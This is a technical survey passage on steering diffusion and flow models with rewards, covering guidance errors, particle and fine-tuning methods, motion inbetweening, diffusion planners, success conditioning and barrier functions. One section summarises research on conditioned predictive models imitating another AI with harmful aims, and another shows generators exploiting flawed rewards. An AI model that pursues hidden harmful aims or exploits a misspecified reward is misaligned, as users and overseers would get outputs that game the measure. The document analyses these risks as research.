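In the door example, the prior made a person at the handle nine times as probable as a draught. Suppose these are the only two possibilities, the reward is 3 points higher for clips with a draught, and λ = 1. Guidance then multiplies the draught's weight by e³, or about 20, so the draught opens the door in 69% of clips instead of 10%. Two clips with the same reward keep their relative odds.

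The reward may depend on any part of the path. A model that denoises all frames together treats the whole clip as one sample, and a penalty added up over the frames,

r(path) = −[c(frame 1) + c(frame 2) + … + c(frame N)]

is a function of that sample like any other. In content time this is a running cost, but in denoising time it falls due only once, when the clip is finished. Path-level steering of such a model is therefore ordinary sample steering, and methods developed for single images carry over.

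Exact steering needs the average of the exponential reward over all the clean paths that a noisy state x could still become:

h(x, τ) = E[exp(λ r(x(0))) | x(τ) = x]

Adding ∇ log h to the score at every noise level gives the ideal distribution. This is the h-transform again, applied in denoising time. Computing h directly would mean finishing the sample many times from each noisy state, so practical methods use substitutes that take less compute.

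### Scaling a classifier or a prompt

Classifier guidance adds a scaled prompt term to the score:

∇ log p(x) + w ∇ log p(y | x)

The guidance formula is exact when w = 1 and the classifier is perfect. With a larger w, it does not match the reward log p(y | x(0)) with λ = w, because it averages the probability over clean samples before raising it to the power w, whereas h raises each sample's probability to the power w before averaging. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) derives this mismatch from Bayes' rule.

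The order of averaging and raising to the power w matters when a noisy state could turn out well or badly. Suppose state A is equally likely to lead to a clip that fits the prompt with probability 0.9 or one that fits with probability 0.1, while state B always leads to clips that fit with probability 0.6. For w = 4, the correct weights are 0.33 for A and 0.13 for B. Averaging first gives 0.06 for A and 0.13 for B, so the sampler gives more weight to B when it should give more to A.

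A learned classifier adds its own errors. In the experiments of *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025), guidance mostly pushed samples away from the classifier's decision boundary, and different classifiers produced entirely different denoising paths.

Classifier-free guidance, from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), combines the scores with and without the prompt as

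w ∇ log p(x | y) + (1 − w) ∇ log p(x)

which Bayes' rule turns into the classifier formula, mismatch included. Papers count the weight in two ways. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026), for example, uses s = w − 1, so plain conditioning is s = 0.

### A Gaussian example

A one-dimensional example shows how large the error can be. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) take a Gaussian variable x with mean 0 and a variance of 2 without the prompt and 1 with it. For example, x could be a route's distance from the centre line of a room at the halfway point. Scaling the final densities gives p(x | y)^w p(x)^(1−w), a Gaussian with variance 2 / (w + 1).

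Now add noise, so that x(τ) = √a x(0) + √(1 − a) ε, where a rises from 0 for pure noise to 1 for clean data. The noised variances are 1 + a without the prompt and 1 with it. Guidance combines these two noised densities, and the combination has variance

(1 + a) / (1 + wa)

But if we add the same noise to the intended final distribution, its variance becomes

1 − a (w − 1) / (w + 1)

For w = 3 and a = ½, the first formula gives a variance of 0.6 and the second gives 0.75. The score of a centred Gaussian is −x divided by its variance, so guidance pulls the sample towards zero 25% too strongly at this noise level.

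The deterministic sampler accumulates this excess. Here the probability-flow equation becomes

d log x / da = −(w − 1) / 2(1 + a)

Integrating from a = 0 to a = 1 shows that x shrinks by a factor of 2^((w−1)/2), which leaves a variance of 2^(1−w). For the stochastic sampler, Bradley and Nakkiran obtain a variance of (2 − 2^(2−2w)) / (2w − 1).

| Guidance weight w | Intended variance | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
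|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

At w = 7.5, the deterministic sampler's routes have a standard deviation of 0.11, when it should be 0.49. The stochastic sampler comes closer because fresh noise partly undoes the earlier shrinkage.

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, give the deterministic sampler's distribution for general densities. It is the intended density multiplied by

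exp(−½ w(w − 1) ∫ g(τ)² |∇ log p(x | y) − ∇ log p(x)|² dτ)

where the integral follows the sample's own denoising path. Samples become rarer if their denoising path crosses states where the scores with and without the prompt disagree. In the Gaussian example with w = 3, this factor works out as exp(−x²), which halves the variance from 0.5 to 0.25.

Guidance can also exaggerate the differences between the outcomes a prompt allows. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solve a case in which the prompted distribution has several clusters and the unprompted one is a single Gaussian in the middle. Guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the middle by the guidance weight w. It also skews the results towards the sample that the sampler produces from a starting noise of zero. With clusters at −3 and 3 and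 w = 3, their formula puts the typical sample about 8 from the middle. They found both effects in large image models, although the concentration around one sample was limited. For routes round a pillar, the equivalent would be needlessly wide detours that resemble each other.

Mirafzali and Marinescu cite an analysis of Gaussian mixtures in which these distortions vanish as the dimension grows, as long as the number of classes doesn't grow exponentially with it. With a continuum of conditions, the distortions remain in every dimension. A pose or a last frame can vary continuously, so the distortions may not vanish when guidance strengthens an endpoint's influence.

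### Rewards on a predicted sample

Many rewards have no noisy version. A program that checks foot contact needs a clean motion, and a judge model needs a clean clip. Diffusion posterior sampling gets round this by scoring x̂(x, τ), the network's prediction of the clean sample, and moving the noisy state uphill after each denoising step:

x ← x + η ∇ₓ r(x̂(x, τ))

where η is a step size. The prediction is an average over possible clean samples, so the method uses the reward of the average instead of the average of the exponential reward. In the pillar example, suppose the reward is −y², which favours routes near the centre line. Every route in the data passes one metre from it, so all the rewards are equal and the distribution shouldn't change. But early predictions average north and south and lie near the centre, where the reward is higher. The gradient then pulls the sample towards a route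 that the prior does not contain.

The problem is worst at high noise. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) illustrates that early predictions of the clean sample often lie far outside the data. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) found that reward estimates based on these predictions are essentially random at high noise, even for two-dimensional data. *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling* (2026) shows that when the reward measures the fit to a noisy observation, the method produces too many samples that fit closely and too few that fit loosely. Setting λ too high has a similar effect.

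Noise optimisation avoids predictions by scoring finished samples. If D is a deterministic sampler that turns noise ε into a path, the update is

ε ← ε + η ∇ r(D(ε))

Each update requires a complete sampling run and a gradient through all its steps, which uses a lot of memory and can be unstable. The larger problem is that the method maximizes the reward, which discards the other good interiors and can move the noise off the thin shell where typical noise lies. It would be correct to sample instead from the ideal distribution's exact counterpart in noise space, which is the Gaussian density of ε multiplied by exp(λ r(D(ε))).

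### Resampling promising candidates

Particle methods run several samples at once and copy the promising ones. If ĥ is any positive estimate of h, each denoising step from x_old to x_new gives a particle the weight

ĥ(x_new) / ĥ(x_old)

The sampler then resamples the particles in proportion to these weights. Multiplying the weights along a complete run cancels the intermediate estimates, as in the h-transform, and leaves exp(λ r(x(0))) divided by the estimate at the start. A poor ĥ therefore doesn't spoil the result if there are enough particles.

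According to Mirafzali and Marinescu, the two main versions differ in how they move the particles. The twisted diffusion sampler adds the gradient of its estimate to the score and corrects the weights by the ratio of the step's original probability to its guided probability. Feynman–Kac steering can leave the steps unchanged and needs no gradient, so a rule checker that returns only yes or no can serve as the reward. In one test, this kind of steering gave an image model with 0.8 billion parameters better prompt fidelity than a fine-tuned model with 2.6 billion. Related weights can correct the mismatch in classifier-free guidance.

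The main error comes from having too few particles. If one interior in a thousand avoids a hazard and the early estimates are uninformative, eight particles include such an interior in fewer than 1% of runs. Resampling can add to this error by removing a good candidate before its quality is visible. The survivors may also all descend from one early particle, so the final set contains eight versions of the same route.

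### Training the steering into the model

Fine-tuning by stochastic optimal control pays for the steering once, during training. It adds a learned drift g(τ) u(x, τ) in the direction of denoising and chooses u to maximise

average of λ r(x(0)) − KL(new denoising paths ‖ original denoising paths)

Adjoint matching turns this problem into a regression. The program runs the current sampler, takes the gradient of λ r at the finished sample, and carries it back along the same denoising path through the original model's drift. The result, a(τ), measures how much a small change at noise level τ would have altered the final reward. Training then lowers the average of

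|u(x(τ), τ) − g(τ) a(τ)|²

Changing the drift can produce the ideal distribution only if the original sampler is "memoryless", meaning that its finished samples don't depend on the starting noise. Suppose half of all starting noises lead to a good interior with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, and the reward multiplies the weight of good interiors by 9. Overall, good interiors should rise from 50% to 90%. But the new drift can't change how often each kind of noise occurs. It raises the first group from 90% to 98.8% and the second from 10% to 50%, for an average of only 74%. With a memoryless sampler, every starting noise would have a 50% chance of leading to a good interior before guidance and a 90% chance after.

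The remaining errors come from training. The network may not learn the best drift. It also learns from samples generated by its current version, which may include few examples of a rare but valuable route.

### When the route becomes fixed

All of these methods depend on when the interior takes shape during denoising. In *Characterizing Motion Encoding in Video Diffusion Timesteps*, Baherwani, Ren and Shrivastava (2025) took 76 real videos, found the noise that would generate each one, and regenerated it with a different subject in the prompt. Using the new prompt from the start changed the motion as well as the appearance, even though the prompt described the same motion. Switching to the new prompt later mostly preserved the motion and still changed the appearance. In three text-to-video models, the boundary lay between timesteps 700 and 900, on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise.

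Other measurements also indicate that the layout settles early. In *Diverse Motion Customization via Control-based Dynamic Optimization* (2026), a classifier could identify which of ten kinds of motion was present from the noisy video 69.8% of the time at step 5 and 90.2% at step 15. In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked a bouncing basketball through the attention layers of a small Wan model. Each frame at first had several candidate positions for the ball, which converged at around step 5 of 50. If an implausible position became dominant early in one frame, it could suppress better positions in neighbouring frames, and the ball might end up floating.

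This pattern seems to persist when the last frame is fixed too. Liu, Wu and colleagues (*Search2Motion*, 2026) used models that receive the first and last frames, and found that attention in the first 10 of 50 steps already indicates an object's route. They run ten seeds (different starting noises) for those 10 steps, then finish only the one whose attention pattern agrees most with the others. This filters out erratic motion, but it would also filter out a valid route that few seeds take.

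In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) compared where motion occurred in the clip predicted at each denoising step with where it occurred in the finished clip. On 4 by 4 mazes, the similarity reached 93% by step 5 of 40. Adding noise back to a partly denoised clip and finishing it again changed at most 25% of the route through the maze by their measure, while using a different seed changed 68%.

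Suppose a reward makes southern routes in the pillar example 100 times as valuable. At τ = 0.5, a noisy position of 0.5 favours the north by about 7 to 1, so exact guidance turns the odds to about 14 to 1 for the south. At τ = 0.2, a sample heading north typically has a noisy position of 0.8, and the odds for the north are about 80 trillion to 1, so the same reward makes no practical difference to which side the route takes. Late guidance can still straighten a route, move a foot onto the floor or sharpen a face.

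The steps that decide the route are thus the ones where predicted rewards are least reliable. One remedy is to run many seeds until the route is just visible, then choose among them. With a budget of 400 network evaluations, Newman and colleagues can either finish ten clips or run 73 for five steps each and finish the best. Selecting early matched ordinary selection among finished clips with less than a third of the evaluations. On 10 by 10 mazes, the two seeds picked early included a solution 9.9% of the time, close to the 11.3% that a perfect choice from the same pool would have achieved, so the candidates limited the result more than the selection method did.

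### Human motion between sparse keyframes

Motion inbetweening allows a direct comparison of several guidance methods. An animator supplies a few poses, called keyframes, and the model generates the movement that connects them. *Generative Motion In-betweening by Diffusion over Continuous Implicit Representations* (Fan, Henderson and Ho, 2026) describes a model that generates 128-frame clips, about four seconds long, from a compact code that describes the pose at every moment. Keyframe error is the average distance between the generated joints and their positions in the keyframes. Multimodality measures how much motions generated from the same keyframes differ. A lower FID means more realistic motion.

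In the first test, the model receives five keyframes at random moments. In the second, it receives eight frames, four at the start and four at the end.

| Method | Random: keyframe error | Random: multimodality | Random: FID | Start and end: keyframe error | Start and end: multimodality | Start and end: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.327 | 1.400 | 0.888 | 0.347 | 1.844 | 1.465 |
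| Noise optimisation | 0.225 | 0.219 | 0.969 | 0.229 | 0.341 | 2.077 |
| Diffusion posterior sampling | 0.185 | 1.270 | 0.781 | 0.156 | 1.379 | 1.495 |
| Fan and colleagues, all steps | 0.098 | 1.090 | 0.450 | 0.091 | 1.145 | 0.669 |
| Fan and colleagues, last 300 of 1,000 steps | 0.111 | 1.284 | 0.484 | 0.109 | 1.627 | 0.656 |

With random keyframes, noise optimisation cut the keyframe error from 0.327 to 0.225 but reduced variety by 84%. Fan and colleagues attribute the lost variety to the small number of denoising steps, which they had to reduce to ten to make the optimisation computationally practical. The search for a maximum could also reduce variety. Running the ten-step sampler without optimisation would distinguish between the two explanations.

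The paper's own method changes the predicted clean code instead of the noisy one. One gradient lowers the keyframe error. The method also blends the predicted motion with a simple interpolation near the keyframes, encodes the result again, and uses a second gradient to pull the prediction towards it. This helps to keep the code within the range of real motions. Removing the second gradient raised the FID with random keyframes from 0.450 to 0.596. The complete method beats the other two on keyframe error and FID in both tests.

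Restricting the method to the last 300 steps preserves more variety, especially between a fixed start and end, where multimodality is 1.627 instead of 1.145. This fits the timing results. The base model has already set the broad movement before those steps, and guidance only adjusts it to meet the poses.

We don't know how much variety is correct, because the data contain only one real motion for each set of keyframes. Exact conditioning would remove some variety by ruling out motions that miss the poses, so a fall from 1.400 to 1.284 might be an improvement. A fall to 0.219 is hard to explain that way.

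Stronger guidance brought diminishing returns. When only the keyframe gradient was used, making it ten times stronger lowered the keyframe error from 0.129 to 0.086, but multimodality fell from 1.103 to 0.991 and FID rose slightly, from 0.596 to 0.617. Raising the classifier-free weight from 1 to 2 did more harm, increasing FID from 0.448 to 1.173 and the keyframe error from 0.108 to 0.119. Multimodality also rose, from 1.012 to 1.179, so variety between samples isn't always a sign of quality.

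The hardest version of the task gives the model only one frame at each end. In this version, NeMF, an older method that optimises a motion code directly, had the lowest keyframe error of the generative models, at 0.022, but a multimodality of only 0.535 and an FID of 6.343. Fan and colleagues' method had an error of 0.081, a multimodality of 2.252 and an FID of 0.524. In the example they show, the figure animated by NeMF barely moved its arms and took unnaturally long strides. A close match at the endpoints is therefore weak evidence of good movement between them.

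### Generating the path piece by piece

A model that generates content in order must apply a reward before the path is complete. When it chooses frame 10, frames 1 to 9 are final and later frames don't exist yet. Exact steering therefore needs a second kind of h, in content time, which is the average of exp(λ r) over all the ways the path could continue from here to the required end. Scoring only the next frame is a poor substitute. In the corridor example, a penalty of 2 on corridor 1 should reduce its share from 60% to 17%. If the penalty applies halfway down the corridor, a sampler that scores only the next step doesn't detect it at the entrance and still sends 60% of the particles in.

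Keeping several unfinished paths and resampling them can help if some of them took a different route. Otherwise the sampler has to go back and change earlier frames, which a streaming model can't do. A model that denoises the whole clip together can change frame 10 in response to a problem in frame 50, at least until the route is settled.

Generating in pieces helps with long tasks. In Newman and colleagues' experiments, single clips mostly failed once the solution needed about 12 moves, so they generated several shorter clips in a row, each starting from the last frame of a successful earlier one. Together with early selection, this raised accuracy on long mazes from 7% to 67%. Their score rewards progress towards the goal and penalises time spent on forbidden squares, so it roughly estimates the content-time h. It could favour the wrong clips in a maze where the right route first leads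 away from the goal.

### When the reward is wrong

Even perfect sampling from the ideal distribution can give bad interiors if the reward is flawed. Suppose a defective kind of clip has a prior probability of one in a million but a reward 1 point higher than all other clips. Guidance of strength λ multiplies its weight relative to other clips by e^λ, so it makes up less than 3% of samples when λ is below 10, but half when λ reaches about 14. The prior limits the effect of reward errors, but less so as guidance gets stronger.

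Guidance towards a video score that rewards stillness, or towards a judge model that misses glitches, would encourage those faults. Correct endpoints don't prevent this, because every candidate shares them and a candidate can exploit the reward entirely through the frames in between.

The penalty on departing from the original model matters for the same reason. Mirafzali and Marinescu point out that fine-tuning methods that maximise reward without this penalty correspond to the limit of infinite λ, where the model produces only the highest-scoring samples, however improbable they were under the original model. In practice, training ends before the model reaches this limit, but the balance between reward and realism then depends on the training budget rather than on a deliberate choice.

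High scores on the rewarded measure can't show whether a model's output has lost variety or natural texture. Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for flow models, raised a text-to-image model's accuracy on the GenEval benchmark from 63% to 95%. GenEval checks properties such as the number, colour and position of objects, so the gain shows only that the model follows prompts better. A fairer test of generated interiors would use measures that the reward leaves out, such as foot sliding or the share of clips that take each route, at several values of λ.

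## Planning from a start state to a goal

A planner takes a robot's present state and a goal, and fills in the states and actions between them. The robot can then try to follow the result, which is a more direct test of the path than any video score. The planners described here learn from recorded behaviour, so the recordings largely determine which routes they tend to produce.

### Diffuser in a maze

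Diffuser, which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2022, denoises a whole plan as a table with one column per time step, and resets the first and last columns to the start and the goal after every denoising step. Suppose two corridors lead from the start to the goal, and 80 of 100 recorded trips between them use the northern one. If the model samples correctly, 80% of its plans go north, even if the southern route is half as long. Short routes are more likely in its plans only if they were more common in the recorded trips. The length of the table can also determine the route. If northern trips take 150 steps and southern trips fit into 100, a table with 100 columns leaves only the southern route.

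Janner and colleagues tested Diffuser in three Maze2D mazes, where the agent earns a reward only at the goal. On a scale where a reference expert scores 100, Diffuser averaged 119.5 with a fixed goal and 129.4 with a new goal in every episode. In the same two settings, IQL, a method that learns the value of each action, averaged 47.0 and 16.9, and MPPI, a planner given the maze's true dynamics, averaged 16.2 and 21.5. Diffuser followed each plan without revising it, so the plans were usually good enough to reach the goal. But the training data came from a controller that travelled between randomly selected places, so it may already have contained many of the routes Diffuser needed.

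### New combinations of familiar segments

Sometimes the only route to a goal is one that nobody has recorded. Suppose half of the recorded trips run from A through a crossing X to B, and the other half from C through X to D. A model that reproduces the recordings exactly gives a trip from A to D zero probability, so conditioning on those endpoints can't produce one. If a model uses only nearby steps, its path after X doesn't depend on where the trip began. It continues to B or D with equal probability, so a quarter of its trips run from A to D.

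Joining segments in this way is called stitching, and it requires the model to produce useful plans that are not in its training data. Diffuser's V-shaped plans were an early example. However, Clark and Shkurti (2025), in *What Do You Need for Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Planning?*, found that standard diffusion planners mostly reproduced combinations from their training data. They attribute this to the networks' architecture. In Diffuser's U-Net, each step of the plan can depend on all the others, and the network handles a segment differently depending on its position in the plan.

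Their own network, Eq-Net, uses only nearby steps at each stage of denoising and treats a segment the same wherever it occurs. They tested it in a maze with start and goal pairs that required new combinations, and wrote the endpoints into the plan as Diffuser does:

| Network | Uses only nearby steps | Ignores position in the plan | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | No | No | 0% |
| U-Net, trained on shifted trips | No | Approximately | 0.4% |
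| Eq-Net with position labels | Yes | No | 13% |
| Eq-Net | Yes | Yes | 84% |

Both properties matter, at least in a task designed to require stitching, but less so when data are plentiful. With enough recordings, every network in the study learned to stitch, and networks trained on more data relied more on nearby steps.

How the endpoints enter the model also matters. In *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models*, O'Mahoney, Yu and Havoutis (2025) trained a flow model on a robot arm's movements between opposite sides of a cross, then tested it on pairs of endpoints that had not appeared together in training. The error was 0.16 when they wrote the endpoints into the plan and 0.71 when they supplied them as a separate input. They attribute the difference to every step receiving the start and end of the whole trip through the separate input, which encourages the model to reproduce complete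 trips. The recordings also needed variety, as the error was 0.81 without random noise in the arm's actions during data collection.

This error compares only the first and last planned states with the required ones, so it doesn't directly show whether the arm could follow the middle of the plan. The paper also treats the U-Net as local, which conflicts with Clark and Shkurti's finding that its steps can draw on the whole plan.

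### Long routes from short recordings

Other planners build a long plan from overlapping pieces. Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, trained a planner called CompDiffuser on maze trips of at most four blocks and tested it on routes of up to 30. The mazes came from OGBench, a collection of goal-reaching tasks. CompDiffuser denoises the pieces together, using the noisy edges of each piece's neighbours as input. Only the first piece is given the start, and only the last is given the goal.

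In the largest mazes, CompDiffuser reached the goal in 68% of episodes with a point-like agent and 65% with a simulated four-legged robot. Much of this success depends on replanning, since the four-legged robot succeeded only 27% of the time when it had to keep to its first plan. The number of pieces in a plan also has to suit the route. If there are too few, the planned states are far apart, and if there are too many, the plan goes back and forth to use up the extra steps.

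Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces, each given its neighbours, doesn't recover the prior for whole paths, because the product counts each link between neighbours twice. Suppose two neighbouring pieces can each use an upper or a lower corridor, and they use the same one in 80% of recordings. Given either piece, the other matches it with probability 0.8, so the product gives agreement a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and disagreement a weight of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. After rescaling, the pieces agree 94% of the time. *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (2026) proposes an alternative to heuristic stitching and reports higher success rates, especially in the largest maze.

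Actual samplers can err in the opposite direction. *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows plans whose pieces are each valid but which pass through a wall when joined, because one piece arrives by the upper corridor and the next leaves by the lower. Each piece starts from its own noise, which can fix its corridor before the neighbouring piece's corridor is determined.

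Their remedy is to give neighbouring pieces correlated noise, while the noise of each piece on its own remains standard Gaussian. If the sign of one noise coordinate decides the corridor, two pieces with correlation χ choose the same one with probability

½ + arcsin(χ) / π

For most neighbours, the paper's main setting gives χ = 0.55, which raises this probability from 50% to 69%. Without retraining, the success rate in the largest maze rose from 68.0% to 77.6% for the point-like agent, from 65.2% to 76.6% for the four-legged robot, and from 42.0% to 54.6% for a simulated humanoid. The original CompDiffuser paper reported 67% for the humanoid, so results from different papers may not be comparable.

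A planner can also choose the route before denoising begins. *Plan First, Diffuse Later* (2026) searches a graph of the maze for a broad route and uses the route's duration to set the plan's length. The diffusion model then supplies the motion along that route. This method succeeded 98.5% of the time on an OGBench task where the recorded trips mostly wander within two or three blocks, compared with 27% for CompDiffuser. Lee and Choi (2025), in *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners*, instead change the data by joining short recordings into longer and more varied ones.

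Long plans are not always necessary. *DiPLO* (2026), a study of robots that move about while handling objects, varied the planning horizon from 0.4 to 2.0 seconds and let the robot replan throughout. Task success differed by at most 5.4 percentage points across horizons, with no consistent trend with length. These horizons are much shorter than the time needed to cross a maze, where a robot that plans only two seconds ahead could easily enter a dead end.

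### Probable, feasible and successful plans

Three questions about a plan are easy to confuse: whether it is probable under the data, whether the robot can carry it out, and whether it would succeed if tried. The answers can differ:

| Plan | Probable under the data? | Can be carried out? | Would succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual corridor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new route through a familiar crossing | No | Yes | Yes |
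| Two familiar segments joined through a wall | Each segment is | No | No |
| A popular shortcut over a bridge that often gives way | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

Diffuser's plans sometimes cross walls, even though the paths in its training data never did. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (2025) found this when the planner was given only a start and a goal, especially in the large maze. *DDAT* (2025) points out that Diffuser learns how actions lead to states only from examples, and nothing in its sampling enforces the laws of motion.

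A plan's probability under the model partly predicts whether the plan is feasible. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) tests this on 100 generated plans in each of two large mazes, using a reconstruction error that tends to be low where the model's density is high. When a plan that crosses a wall is compared with one that doesn't, the first has the higher error 83% of the time in one maze and 76% in the other, so some plans that cross walls look more probable than valid ones. Disagreement where pieces of a plan overlap was a better predictor, at 92% and 88%.

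Steering a model away from plans that look infeasible can make its plans less varied. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (2023) used an automatic detector to steer Diffuser away from infeasible plans, which improved its scores in five of six maze tasks. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* later found that this method also left the plans clustered around fewer routes.

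The plan with the highest predicted reward may not be feasible either. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) describes planners that generate many candidate plans and execute the first action of the highest-scoring one. The robot may be unable to perform that action, so the paper's method scores feasibility separately from predicted reward. Safety filters address a related problem by checking or correcting the robot's motion.

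### When a lucky outcome looks normal

In a maze, the same actions always lead to the same place, but in other settings the outcome can depend on chance. Suppose a delivery robot can take a weak bridge, which holds 20% of the time, or a road, which gets it to the goal 90% of the time. If 90% of recorded trips took the bridge, then out of 1,000 trips, 180 reached the goal over the bridge and 90 by road. A model trained on these trips and conditioned on reaching the goal therefore plans to use the bridge two times out of three, and the bridge holds in all of these plans.

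A robot that copies these choices reaches the goal in

⅔ × 0.2 + ⅓ × 0.9 = 43%

of its trips, although every plan ends there. Always taking the road would succeed 90% of the time. More recordings wouldn't help, because the model already has the correct conditional distribution.

The optimism arises because the h-transform reweights every step of a path, including both the robot's choices and events in the world. It raises the probability that the robot takes the road from 10% to 33%, which the robot can copy. It also raises the probability that the bridge holds from 20% to 100%, which the robot can't bring about.

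Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrate this with a choice between a safe action, which always pays 1, and two gambles. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If all three actions are equally common in the data, a model conditioned on a return of 1 chooses this gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17. They trained a Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from the current state and a target return, and it averaged −0.02. They note that this weakness went largely unnoticed because most standard benchmarks involve little or no randomness.

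They also prove that, with unlimited data and exact learning, a policy conditioned on a goal reliably achieves it if and only if conditioning on that goal leaves the probabilities of the world's responses unchanged. A goal that a bridge trip reaches only by luck does not meet this condition.

Conditioning on success can still be useful. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that copying the actions from successful trips, if done exactly, never lowers the success rate. In the bridge example, it raises the rate from 27% to 43%, a relative gain of 60%. For a single choice, this gain equals

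(standard deviation of the success rates / their mean)² = (0.21 / 0.27)² = 0.60

where both quantities weight each action by how often the recorded trips took it. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the overall rate barely moves, from 50% to 50.005%. So copying successful trips is a cautious way to improve, as long as nobody takes the plans' perfect success rate as a forecast.

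This guarantee covers only the event the model is conditioned on. In Paster and colleagues' example, conditioning raises the chance of a return of 1 from 50% to 83%, but doesn't prevent large losses. Russo simulates a choice among 100 actions, where one reliably returns about 0.9 and the others average 0.5 but vary widely. A moderately high target favours the reliable action. If the target is too high, the erratic actions reach it more often, and the average return falls below that of the original policy.

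### Proposed repairs

One fix is to repeat the procedure, conditioning each new policy on success. In the bridge example, every round multiplies the odds of taking the road by 4.5, and the success rate rises from 27% to 43%, then 68%, then 84%. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, this process converges to the best policy among the actions that the first policy sometimes takes. If no recorded trip used the road, more rounds will not introduce it. The proof also assumes that the success rates are exact. In practice, each round would generally need new trips with the latest policy.

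ESPER, the method of Paster and colleagues, instead removes luck from the target. It groups recorded trips so that knowing a trip's group doesn't help predict chance events, then replaces each trip's return with its group's average. The ideal groups here would be bridge trips, with an average of 0.2, and road trips, with an average of 0.9. A robot given a target of 0.9 then takes the road. In Connect Four against an opponent with random moves, ESPER scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for conditioning on returns. In the number puzzle 2048, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.57.

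*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) separates what an agent controls from what it doesn't, and warns that a learned summary of the future can still contain information about chance events. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) estimates the best return the data support and conditions the model on that estimate, which keeps a user from setting an unrealistic target.

### What else would explain the outcome?

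Conditioning on an outcome also changes which earlier events are likely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone discovering buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, which implies that the treasure was already there yesterday. The paper applies this reasoning to advanced language models that predict what someone would observe. If a user conditions such a model on a researcher starting a project and asks for the result a year later, the model has to infer the hidden events in between.

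The best explanation for an unlikely observation may be one the user doesn't want. In another example, the model observes that a man has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. If it knows a lot about him and would have foreseen any ordinary reason to leave, it might infer that there was an earthquake. Also, the user can condition the model only on observations, not on facts. A camera image of a diamond in a vault may mean that the diamond is safe, or that a thief has put a screen in front of the camera.

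Suppose one research project in 10,000 succeeds, and one in 1,000 falsely reports success. A user conditions the model on a report of success to see how a project might succeed. If every real success leads to a report, about 91% of the samples contain a false report.

Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about models predicting text by other AI systems. If an AI is the most likely author of the requested text, the model would predict what that AI would write, and that AI might have harmful aims. They suggest choosing conditions that make a human author more likely.

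This argument concerns hypothetical uses of predictive models, and its examples are thought experiments. It also assumes that a language model works as a predictor of the world, which is presented as one possibility among several. The video model that turned a dog round instead of making it walk backwards is a mild example of a related effect. It reached the required last frame by a more familiar route than the one requested. That example is little evidence of how a language model would infer hidden causes. One way to test this would be to train a model on a simulated world where the frequency of every cause is known, then condition it on increasingly rare outcomes and count how often each cause appears in its samples.

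## Keeping planned trajectories out of unsafe states

A generated plan can end at the goal and still hit something on the way. A finite running cost makes such plans less likely but never reduces their probability to zero. Several groups have therefore combined diffusion and flow planners with control barrier functions, a tool from control theory that sets a hard limit on how a robot may move near danger. The guarantee depends on whether the limit applies to the denoising steps, the finished plan or the robot's actual motion.

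### Safe sets and barrier functions

Let h be a function of the robot's state that is non-negative wherever the state is safe. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set. For a robot driving towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall in metres. A barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α h

With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but at only 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.5 metres away. Its distance from the wall at time t is at least h(0) exp(−αt), so it never hits the wall.

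A plan is a list of separate states, so planners need a discrete version. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, use

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(current state)

where α is now a fraction between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a robot 1 metre from the wall must be at least 0.8 metres away after one step and 0.64 metres after two. With α = 1, the next state only has to be safe. If the first state is safe and every step satisfies the condition, all later states are safe too.

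The robot also has to be able to satisfy the condition, so a function h is a control barrier function only if every safe state has at least one allowed control that satisfies it. Distance to the wall fails this test for a car with limited brakes. At 10 metres per second and 5 metres from the wall, the car is still in the safe set, but if it can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop. Subtracting the stopping distance gives h = distance − speed²/10, which solves the problem because this state then counts as unsafe.

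### One plan at three levels

In the earlier example of a room with a round pillar of radius 0.5 metres, h is the distance in metres from the pillar's centre minus 0.5, and the plan is a list of waypoints 0.1 seconds apart.

Early in denoising, noise scatters the waypoints and some land inside the pillar. A program can push each waypoint out and keep it out for the remaining denoising steps. But one waypoint may end up 0.6 metres west of the centre and the next 0.6 metres east. Both have h = 0.1, so the pair satisfies the discrete barrier condition, but the robot would have to pass through the pillar to get from one to the next.

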